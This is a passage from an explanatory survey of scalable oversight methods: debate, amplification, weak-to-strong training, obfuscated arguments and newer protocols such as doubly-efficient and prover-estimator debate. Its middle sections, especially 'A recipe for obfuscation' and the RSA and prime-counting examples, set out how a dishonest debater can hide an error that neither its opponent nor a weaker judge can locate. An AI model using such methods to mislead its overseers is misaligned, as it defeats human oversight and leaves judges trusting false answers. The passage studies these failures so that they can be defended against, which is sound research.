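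The judge in the holiday debate had forgotten about the passport but understood the point once Alice raised it. In ordinary amplification, someone has to think to ask about the passport, and if no person would, the Questioner won't either. So debate can work even when good subquestions are too hard for people to think of, if the judge can follow them once a debater raises them.

Debates can also be shallower than amplification. If the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate about the best one needs only two statements. Alice names a destination, and Bob names a better one if it exists. Amplification has to run something like a knockout tournament, finding the best destination in each half of the list and comparing the two. A million destinations take about 20 levels, which is few enough that depth matters less than the problem of finding the right question among a huge number of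 possible ones.

This advantage goes away if developers train the Questioner adversarially, rewarding it for subquestions that expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner then does Bob's job. The adversarial training is what helps with superhumanly difficult questions, and developers can use it in amplification too.

Christiano and colleagues instead emphasise who answers the subquestions. In amplification an independent copy of the model answers each one, but in debate the debaters answer them while defending their own answers to the main question. The copy that looks up flights therefore has no reason to favour Bali. But nobody in ordinary amplification gains anything by finding the copy's mistakes.

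### Why amplification climbs in small steps

Amplification's reputation for needing small gaps probably comes from how models are trained with it. Christiano and colleagues write that at each point in training, the person with copies of X is only "modestly smarter" than X alone. But the complexity result describes a model that already answers every question as the person working with copies of that model would, regardless of how it was trained.

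The training needs small steps because the person's answers are only as good as the subanswers. If X can follow a program for 1,000 steps, two copies can help the person follow one for 2,000. If the person asks the copies about a billion steps, they return guesses, and X trains on an answer built from them.

Developers could take bigger steps by letting the helpers split their questions further before X trains on the result. In the halving example, covering ten levels at once would take 1,024 calls to X for each training question, and covering all 100 would take 2<sup>100</sup>. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that piecing together the small deductions in the toy problems by hand would take exponential effort. Training X after each level avoids this exponential growth.

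So the small gap in amplification is between one version of the model and the next, and the gap between the final model and the unaided person can be as large as in debate. A debate judge is weaker than the debaters, but the amplified system, meaning the person with copies of X, is somewhat stronger than the X being trained. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version that uses this extra strength by having the amplified system inspect the model whenever it changes.

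Arbital's *Informed oversight* argues that even an overseer smarter than the model can struggle to reward it correctly. For example, a teacher who is better read than a student may still not recognize that the student copied an essay. This matters because Christiano and colleagues expect many real applications to use rewards instead of the direct imitation in their experiments.

Mistakes can also build up from one level to the next. Each answer in the halving example depends on two subanswers, so if nobody catches the errors, the chance of a wrong answer can roughly double at every level. An error rate of one in a million would become large after about 20 levels. Amplification has its own version of the obfuscated arguments problem, since the person may be unable to tell which subanswer is wrong.

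### Weak-to-strong training

Weak-to-strong training uses a small model to supervise a large one, without trying to improve the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced it as a way to study the supervision of superhuman models before any exist. The small model stands in for the human, and the large one for the superhuman system.

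They first trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the large model gets 90% with correct labels, and the student gets 75% with the supervisor's labels, PGR is 15/30, or one half. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0.

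We can expect a value above 0 because the large model already contains a lot of knowledge. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor only has to indicate which knowledge the model should report, and rough labels may be enough for that.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. Also rewarding GPT-4 during training for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real oversight. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

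They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. First, a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, so it could easily learn to imitate our errors, whereas their large models may not have had an easy way to imitate a small model's errors. Second, their large models had read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks. No such text exists for superhuman work, so the relevant knowledge may be harder to draw out.

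### What happens as the supervisor falls behind

The early results depended on the gap. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used an image-recognition benchmark and found that PGR was high when the supervisor was nearly as good as the student could be, and fell steadily as the gap widened. The confidence term helps most where the gap is largest. According to *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), it raised the median PGR for the widest gaps in the OpenAI experiments from about 25% to nearly 80%. It does this by giving the model's opinion more weight relative to the supervisor's. This helps if the model's confident opinions are correct, but the supervisor is poorly placed to judge whether they are.

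Later work has improved the scores. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models fit their training data so well that they learn the supervisor's wrong labels along with the right ones. By improving both the labels and the choice of questions, Shi and colleagues reached a PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematical benchmarks. In 2026 Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 search on their own for ways to raise PGR. This kind of search is possible because a program can compute the score, but the program needs the correct labels. On a task that no person can evaluate, nobody can measure how much of the gap the student has recovered.

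Theoretical results on large gaps are mixed. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, studied a simplified mathematical model in which the teacher's labels are barely better than random guesses. Depending on the setting, the student either generalises successfully or ends up guessing too. Very poor labels can be enough in principle, because random errors cancel out over many examples, though errors that follow a pattern do not.

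In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) obtained a more precise result for a simple kind of neural network. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, which matches a known limit on how well any such student can do. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth therefore cuts the student's to about a hundredth, but if the teacher gets worse, the student gets worse faster. They also identified conditions under which the student improves by less than this, or not at all.

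*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error in classification tasks. The main limits come from the training objective and from the weak model, which has to generalise well and have confidence that matches how often it is right. The strong model also must not be trained for too long.

### Better training can make the student worse

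That last condition shows why weak-to-strong training has no worst-case guarantee like debate's. In its plain form, it rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, so a student that matched them perfectly would reproduce every mistake. Hubinger's table similarly puts imitation of a person in P, because a perfect imitator can do only what the person can. The student beats its supervisor only because training stops short of the optimum, or because the truth is easier to learn than the supervisor's errors.

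On paper, more capable models and better training should bring the answers from debate and amplification closer to the truth, because the theorems about both methods imply that the answers are right at the optimum. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable student might have more knowledge, but it might also be better at predicting its supervisor's labels.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reflects this difference, crediting debate with formal guarantees under idealised assumptions but describing weak-to-strong generalisation as a hypothesis. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis for present models, but we lack a reason to expect success when the supervisor's errors are systematic and easy to predict, as they tend to be when people judge work far beyond them.

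### Using debate to produce the labels

The methods can also be combined, since debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgments and weak-to-strong training is meant to make better use of whatever judgments are available. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) does this directly. Two models argue for and against an answer to a science question, a weak model reads their final arguments and labels the answer, and a strong model trains on the labels.

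Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use debate one stage earlier. Copies of the strong model debate each example, and the weak model sees their arguments while it trains on correct labels. The weak model then labels new examples for the strong model. Because long arguments can confuse a single weak model, the method combines the judgments of several. The combined approach did better on OpenAI's weak-to-strong language benchmarks. It still needs correct labels to train the weak model, so this kind of test can't cover the hardest questions.

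In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved the labels only when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They compared a judge who hears from a critic with one who hears only from the model defending its own answer, using programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, and in those three the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at spotting errors, and debate made no difference.

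Even if debate produces good labels, a judge with a fixed blind spot, like the one who believed that 15 is prime, will make the same error in every label the blind spot affects. A strong student can learn that error as easily as it learns the truth.

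## What goes wrong when the debaters have limited power?

Real debaters have limited computing power, so the PSPACE theorem guarantees nothing about them. Irving and colleagues knew in 2018 that debaters might not be able to play optimally. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could exploit this, often by building an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate.

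An obfuscated argument is a large argument made invalid by a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Self-play doesn't help, because the problem doesn't depend on one debater being stronger than the other. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes it as a failure that occurs between equally powerful debaters when their power is limited.

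Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have unlimited power. They hoped that models would represent problems in clever ways that let them answer questions whose full arguments are exponentially long in human terms. The debaters would then unpack only the disputed parts for the judge. But this requires the honest debater to know which part to dispute.

### The factoring example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors except 1 and itself. Bob knows this is false, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor.

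A simple test of this kind uses the fact that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>p−1</sup> by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, 2<sup>14</sup> is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, and the calculation shows this without finding the factors 3 and 5. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses the Miller-Rabin test in its version of the example. That test builds on the same fact but is more reliable, and it is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

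Alice defends her claim as follows.

1. If the number had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, so she only needs to rule out numbers up to there.
2. She picks a number X in that range and claims that there is no factor below X, and none from X upwards. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be on either side.
3. Bob disputes one of the two claims, and Alice splits that interval in the same way.
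4. After about a thousand rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it divides RSA-2048.

One of Alice's two claims is false at the start, but Bob doesn't know which. If he guesses each time, his chance of ending at the factor is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>, so in almost every debate the judge finds that the last number isn't a factor, as Alice said.

Bob can't do much better than guessing. If he could reliably pick the false half, his choices would lead him to the factor, so a winning strategy would also be a method of factoring RSA-2048. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Alice has to do almost no work. The moves are the same as in the prime-counting debate, but there Bob knew the true counts and could see which half was wrong.

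Bob could instead argue that a test shows the number is composite, and give a proof that the test works. But Alice can then make the same complaint about his proof that he made about her argument, that it has a mistake somewhere but she doesn't know where. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof is correct, but so is almost every step the judge could check in Alice's argument.

A different rule for judging doesn't obviously fix this. If an argument stands until someone finds the error, Alice's false argument stands, but if a debater can defeat an argument by insisting that it must have an error somewhere, long honest arguments lose too. Spot checks don't help much either. With one error in 1,000 steps, the judge would have to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to check that many steps doesn't need a complicated debate, because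 the debaters can write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human can check them.

### Hiding an error in a count

Dishonest debaters can do something similar without cryptography. In their earlier writeup, Barnes and colleagues called this the "long computation problem" and gave an example about counting.

Suppose the debaters can count primes exactly in short ranges but only estimate the count in long ones. They happen to know the exact total for one long range, and Alice claims a total that is eight too high. She estimates the count for each half and adds about four to each, which Bob can't distinguish from estimation error. He picks a half at random, and she splits the remaining excess again.

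After three rounds, the disputed range contains about one extra prime, and each further choice has an even chance of excluding it. If the debaters need 20 rounds to reach a range they can count exactly, Bob will find an error in only about one debate in 130,000.

### The physics debates

The human debates used problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little mathematics. One debater had to defend the right answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

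The debaters, who included the researchers and contractors, knew more physics than the judges, many of whom were online workers. Barnes and Christiano wanted attentive workers who would still struggle with the physics, so they accepted those who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong.

Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The researchers then changed the rules to counter one dishonest tactic after another, such as evading questions or using ambiguous words, but they found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments.

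Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and a longer jet. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake when she played the honest side.

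A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but that would mean weighing one whole argument against another. Barnes and colleagues expected such comparisons to work less well in subjects the judge doesn't understand, and wanted the judge to decide one very small claim instead.

Barnes and Christiano later drew obfuscated arguments as trees for three of the problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree has the dishonest answer at the top, and each claim sits above the subclaims that are supposed to imply it. The flaw may be a false subclaim or a place where the subclaims don't support the claim above. Near the top, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every node.

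### A recipe for obfuscation

They give a general method for building such an argument.

1. Start with the answer that the debater has to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim is substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
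4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend both of these claims in the same way, and keep going.

Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it is easy to argue for a false answer.

An example from formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Let F be the false answer. Alice picks a statement A whose truth neither debater can determine, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, Alice's second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false. Exactly one of her claims is wrong, but neither debater can tell which.

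She then defends each claim with two more, using new uncertain statements B and C. This gives four claims, and again exactly one is false.

| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | If B, then A |
| False | False | Either | If (if B, then A), then A |
| True | Either | True | If C, then (if A, then F) |
| True | Either | False | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) |

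If A, B and C are each as uncertain as a coin toss, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims. One of them is false, and Alice knows no more than Bob about which one.

### Telling these arguments from honest ones

A judge could in principle look for signs of obfuscation, such as a debater giving an argument that isn't their own reason for holding the belief. But honest debaters often do this too. An expert may reach an answer by intuition and then have to build a quite different argument for someone who lacks that intuition.

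Obfuscated arguments are also long, and one error can invalidate the whole argument. Honest arguments about the same physics problems had the same weakness. One honest argument tree already had about 30 nodes when Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of it. At the points where the debaters disagreed most, one side gave a probability of about 100% and the other 96%, and judges often needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

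This is good evidence that people can build obfuscated arguments about ordinary physics, but much weaker evidence of how often such arguments would win. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a debater could get good at the strategy with practice. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws or measured how often judges fell for the arguments. They also thought that models might be better at this strategy than people.

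*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and suggests that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The water-pipe debate fits that description, but the researchers built the trees on purpose. These experiments couldn't show whether debaters would discover the strategy during training.

### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are in P, "we can only trust conclusions in MA". MA is short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time and can flip coins, and he decides whether to accept the proof. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a way of checking such that

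- when the answer is yes, Merlin can write a proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- when the answer is no, Arthur accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever Merlin writes.

Arthur can repeat the check with new coin flips to make mistakes as rare as he likes. Without the coins, this would be NP, so MA is just above NP. It is also within Σ<sub>2</sub>P, the class for two-statement debates, and far below the PSPACE of the theorem. With bounded debaters, extra rounds add essentially nothing to what one written proof could establish. For instance, there is no known short proof that the first player wins in turn-limited Go, so the judge could not trust that claim.

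The limit comes from what the debaters can write down. A commenter on the post suggested that, before the debate starts, both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands. Each could then quote any step in the other's argument that was wrong or unsupported. One of the researchers agreed that this works and said it was close to how they would run debate in practice. But a debater in P can only write an argument of polynomial length, which serves the same purpose as Merlin's proof.

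MA is only an upper limit, because Merlin can search for a proof forever, while a debater in P may never find one, even if it is short. In practice, debate may let people check arguments too large for them to check alone, but those arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano allow an exception for arguments that can survive a few errors. Such an argument fails only if it has many errors, and random checks would find some of them. Later protocols build on this exception.

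Barnes and Christiano thought the restriction to MA had caused serious problems in the human debates. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert has concepts that make the argument short, and may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than proof.

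### Short for the AI, long for the human

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this difference more precisely. It represents the judge as a human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time and whose answers are treated as true. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, a computer can do the statistics, but a person has to decide whether each study has clear methodological flaws. The debaters can predict the oracle's answers, and only questions put to a person count towards the amount of human judgment used.

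Suppose an argument takes T steps when every step is simple enough for the human oracle to check. The AI may be able to make the same argument in far fewer steps, t, because it knows things the human doesn't. The post models this knowledge as a second oracle, which can answer some questions where the human would say "I don't know". Each of these answers can replace a long series of steps that the human could check.

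If an AI-checkable argument has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify, the full human-checkable argument has a million steps. Debate seems to offer a shortcut. Alice writes out the 1,000 AI-checkable steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice writes out the 1,000 human-checkable steps behind it. Bob disputes one of those, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level of the same kind, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

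The shortcut works only if Bob can tell which AI step is wrong. Alice can fill her argument with steps whose answers neither debater knows, and get just one of them wrong. Bob then has to go through the human steps behind all 1,000, which brings the debate back to a million steps. Buhl and colleagues call this the primary failure mode for the part of their safety case in which debate has to match the result of a much longer process of human checking. Expanding the whole debate would reveal the error, but would take too many steps to be practical.

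The human version of an AI's argument can't be arbitrarily longer than the original. Human judgment is a kind of computation, and a standard assumption in computer science is that one computation can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But that polynomial could be t<sup>100</sup>, where t is the number of steps in the AI's argument, so a ten-step argument could take 10<sup>100</sup> human steps.

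The gap can be especially large when a model has learned something from examples. In Barnes's example, a debater claims, based on what it saw in training, that energy arguments tend to work better than force arguments on physics problems. The AI reaches this conclusion in one step. To prove it to a judge, the debater could say how well each approach did on each half of the training data, and keep splitting the half that its opponent disputes. But neither debater remembers the results for every example, so both are back to guessing which half is wrong. Barnes thought debate would need help from another method to deal with this kind of knowledge.

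### How a wider judge gap gives liars more room

In the PSPACE theorem, a debater with unlimited power can find an error in an argument of any length, so it doesn't matter how slowly the debater must take the judge through it. The judge's ability matters again when the debaters' power is limited.

Suppose the debaters can write out and check a million steps, and their AI-checkable argument has 1,000 steps. If the judge needs 100 small steps for each step, the human-checkable version has 100,000 steps. The debaters can write it out, and Bob can find any error in it. If a less capable judge needs a million small steps for each step, the full version has a billion steps, a thousand times more than the debaters can handle. The debaters and the question are the same in both cases, but Alice has far more places to hide an error when the judge is weaker.

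An expert judge might accept in one step that the jets from the two pipes must be equal because energy is conserved. A judge who had never heard of energy would need a much longer explanation, and Alice could obfuscate any part of it.

As models improve and people don't, the human-checkable version of what a model knows could therefore keep getting longer. Obfuscation need not get worse with every generation, though, because a more capable model can also search longer arguments for errors and may find simpler ways to explain things. The risk depends on whether the debaters' ability to check human-checkable arguments keeps up with the length of those arguments. It is greatest when a model's concepts give it the answer quickly but don't help it find mistakes in an argument written for people.

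### How common would this be?

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that a proof about a primality test is fairly short, so Alice should be able to find any mistake in it. Finding a factor of RSA-2048 is extremely hard, so the judge can infer very little from Bob's failure to find one. The judge could reasonably distrust any argument that relies on such a search.

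This reply works when the honest debater can explain why the opponent's argument is suspicious. In mechanics, Barnes might notice that someone had used forces where energy would be simpler, but she said she would have no idea which approaches were reasonable in quantum physics. An expert's sense that an argument is needlessly messy may also come from having solved hundreds of problems, and that kind of knowledge is hard to justify in a debate. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so even experts' failure to find an error isn't always good evidence that there is none.

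Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to build in most subjects. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy when the argument is about a number's factors, but in many other cases a lie might soon contradict something else the debater has said. If researchers could identify the conditions that make obfuscation possible, judges could be wary of arguments that meet them. In 2025 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described ways of avoiding the problem as an active area of research.

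A reply to that comment suggested that weak forms of obfuscation are common but manageable. For example, if someone asks for the best holiday destination, Alice may offer the best one she has found while knowing that a longer search would probably turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob could win if he had more computing power than Alice. Developers could therefore run the debate twice, giving the extra power to a different debater each time, and see whether the answer changes. Factoring is different because knowing that a factor exists is so much easier than finding it. Even with a thousand times more computing power, Bob wouldn't find a factor of RSA-2048.

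## Can new protocols protect an honest debater with limited power?

A liar with an obfuscated argument wins because the error is easy to plant but very hard to find. Researchers have developed two main protocols to address this. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out every step, so Bob can find an error by checking each one. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely the error is to be in each part of the argument, rather than find it.

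### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly" efficient because the honest debater and the judge must both use little computation, while the dishonest debater can use an unlimited amount.

Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step is either a simple calculation or a question a person could answer. The basic protocol is very short.

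1. Alice writes out all T steps. Where a step needs human judgment, she writes what she predicts a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and the earlier results it uses, puts at most one question to a person, and decides.

This is the same idea as in the debate about a circuit's gates, except that some of the steps are human judgments. Bob finds a wrong step by doing the task himself and comparing his work with Alice's. How much computing power Alice used to construct her lie doesn't matter, because every step is written out and easy to check.

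For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs O(T log T) time, which is enough to do the task once with a little bookkeeping. The debate requires at most one human judgment, however many steps the task has.

The paper's motivating example is a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but developers can't pay lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example. With this protocol, a lawyer would read only the disputed passage. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the two models still run the protocol after training. No people take part at that stage, and the developers trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

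Alice may also have to come up with the plan. If the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, she can propose a way of reviewing the research, argue that it is sound, and then carry it out. Bob can dispute any step. The time limit covers defending the plan and carrying it out, but not finding it, since the theorem assumes Alice already has a plan.

### When people give different answers

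Two people may disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The paper therefore treats a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. This randomness brings back the problem of the fair coin that Alice claims landed heads 100 times in a row.

The solution is to stop Alice from choosing the outcomes. At each uncertain step she states only a probability, for example that three quarters of people would call the study flawed. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is completely random as long as at least one debater chose at random, so the liar can't control it. If the result is at most 0.75, the study counts as flawed, and the review continues from there.

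Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to a sample of people. If close to three quarters of them see a flaw, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

A small error in Alice's probability may be too small for the judge to detect, and many small errors could add up over a long task. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how sensitive the task is to such errors. A task is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most some small amount changes the probability of the final result by at most K times that amount. Suppose a researcher asks many people a yes-or-no question. One wrong answer hardly changes the share who say yes, but it does change whether the number who say yes is odd or even. The paper describes asking whether that number is odd or even as almost meaningless when the answers come from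 people.

For a K-Lipschitz task, the judge needs on the order of K<sup>2</sup> human answers, and the honest debater's time also grows by a factor of K<sup>2</sup>. A true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes mistakes as rare as the developers like.

The number of human answers still doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it is large. With the constants printed in the paper, a single disputed probability would take about 20 million human answers even for K = 1, because the judge has to notice differences of one part in 600. A practical version would presumably have to accept much less precision. The authors also checked a version of this theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

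### The price of writing everything out

Alice has to produce the whole human-checkable argument, which recursive debate was meant to avoid. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that if she has written some software, she has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Suppose a claim splits into q subclaims, each of those splits into q more, and this goes on for d levels. The bottom level then has q<sup>d</sup> claims that a person could judge, or a million if q = 10 and d = 6. Doubly-efficient debate requires the human to judge only one of these, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that the debaters' work still grows like q<sup>d</sup>.

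This protocol deals with obfuscation by accepting only arguments that the debaters can write out in full. The judge can be much slower than the debaters, and the dishonest debater can be much more powerful than the honest one. But a debater can't use the protocol to defend a correct answer that would take 10<sup>20</sup> human-sized steps to explain, even if it can produce that answer.

### Setting traps

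*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one way to return to recursion. Bob can't find the factor that would refute Alice's argument that RSA-2048 is prime, but he can show that she has no grounds for making claims of that kind.

Bob picks two large primes and gives their product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims that some range contains no factors, Bob may be able to refute it immediately, because he knows the factors. If the copy admits that it can't tell, this suggests that Alice couldn't tell either when she made the same kind of claim about RSA-2048.

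Bob must be able to make a problem together with its secret answer, and Alice must not be able to tell his problem from a real one. Factoring meets both conditions, but some other problems don't. In some puzzles, for example, the solver must find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function, a kind of scrambling function, produce a particular output. Making such a puzzle along with its solution can be as hard as solving one.

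A commenter objected that Alice could always say "I don't know" to Bob's problem and still claim to know the answer to the original one. One of the authors replied that they would need a way to show that the two problems are similarly hard, and that they didn't know how to make this protocol work. He added that they had a different protocol with better properties on the way.

### Letting Bob set the odds

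That protocol was prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to say where he is wrong. Bob is a bit like a bookmaker, who doesn't need to know which horse will win, only to set odds that the customer can't beat.

At the start, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol randomly draws yes or no, using Bob's probability for yes, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows.

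1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then be true.
5. Alice gains or loses according to how this compares with Bob's earlier probability.
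6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

After d rounds, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict takes the place of the random draw.

If k more levels lie between the current claim and the human's verdict, Alice's reward is

r<sup>k</sup> · a · (m − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and m is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The number a is 1 if Alice calls p too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she calls it about right. The factor r is less than 1, so the stakes grow as the debate goes deeper and are highest when the human decides. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

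Suppose Bob says a claim is 30% likely, Alice says this is too low, and Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%. On average, Alice gains 0.5 times the stake for that round. She would have lost the same amount if she had said 30% was too high. Bob therefore has to be consistent from round to round, and in the last round he has to agree with the human.

In older versions of recursive debate, Bob chose which subclaim to pursue, so he had to know where the error was. Now Alice chooses, and she gains from Bob's ignorance only if she knows more than he does.

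### One hidden error

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

Bob says that one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, and the main claim has a 0% chance. This matches what Bob originally said about the main claim, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison.

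She then has to pick a subclaim and bet that Bob's 90% is too low or too high. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. Betting that it is too high also averages zero. If she hides the error another level down, Bob spreads his doubt over the new subclaims and gives each a 99% chance of being true. In general, Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being the false one, then 1/q<sup>2</sup> at the next level, and so on.

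In the RSA-2048 argument, Bob says the factor is equally likely to be on either side of X. Alice can't reliably do better than chance unless she can factor the number.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts everything into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are. A reviewer can reasonably give the code a low probability of working even without finding a bug.

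### Stability

Bob can also misuse this freedom. Suppose Alice makes a *true* claim that depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, but the main claim looks certain to be false. Alice knows that all 100 probabilities are wrong, but she wins only a hundredth of the stake by challenging any one of them.

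The protocol therefore needs a limit on how far small errors in the subclaims can add up. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, his resulting probability for the main claim is within ρε of the truth, however his errors depend on one another. A low ρ means a robust argument. In the example with 100 necessary subclaims, errors of 1% in the subclaims could make Bob's probability for the main claim wrong by 100%, so ρ is 100.

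Evidence that depends on a majority of studies does much better. Suppose a judge should accept a claim if most of the 99 published studies on it are sound and support it, and 66 do. The claim fails only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong, leaving no more than 49. So if Bob gives the claim a probability δ of being false, he must expect at least 17δ of the studies to be wrong on average. But if he gives each of the 66 a probability of at most ε of being wrong, he can expect at most 66ε wrong studies. So δ is at most 66/17 times ε, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does the same calculation with fractions. At least one sixth of all the studies must be wrong, out of the two thirds that support the claim, which gives a ρ of 4.

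| Supporting studies out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

The rule is the same in every row, but the argument is fragile only when the majority is narrow. Scientists already check for something like this in meta-analyses, often repeating the analysis with each study left out in turn to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them.

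### How growing stakes catch a lying estimator

The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level, which exactly cancels Bob's ability to dilute a lie.

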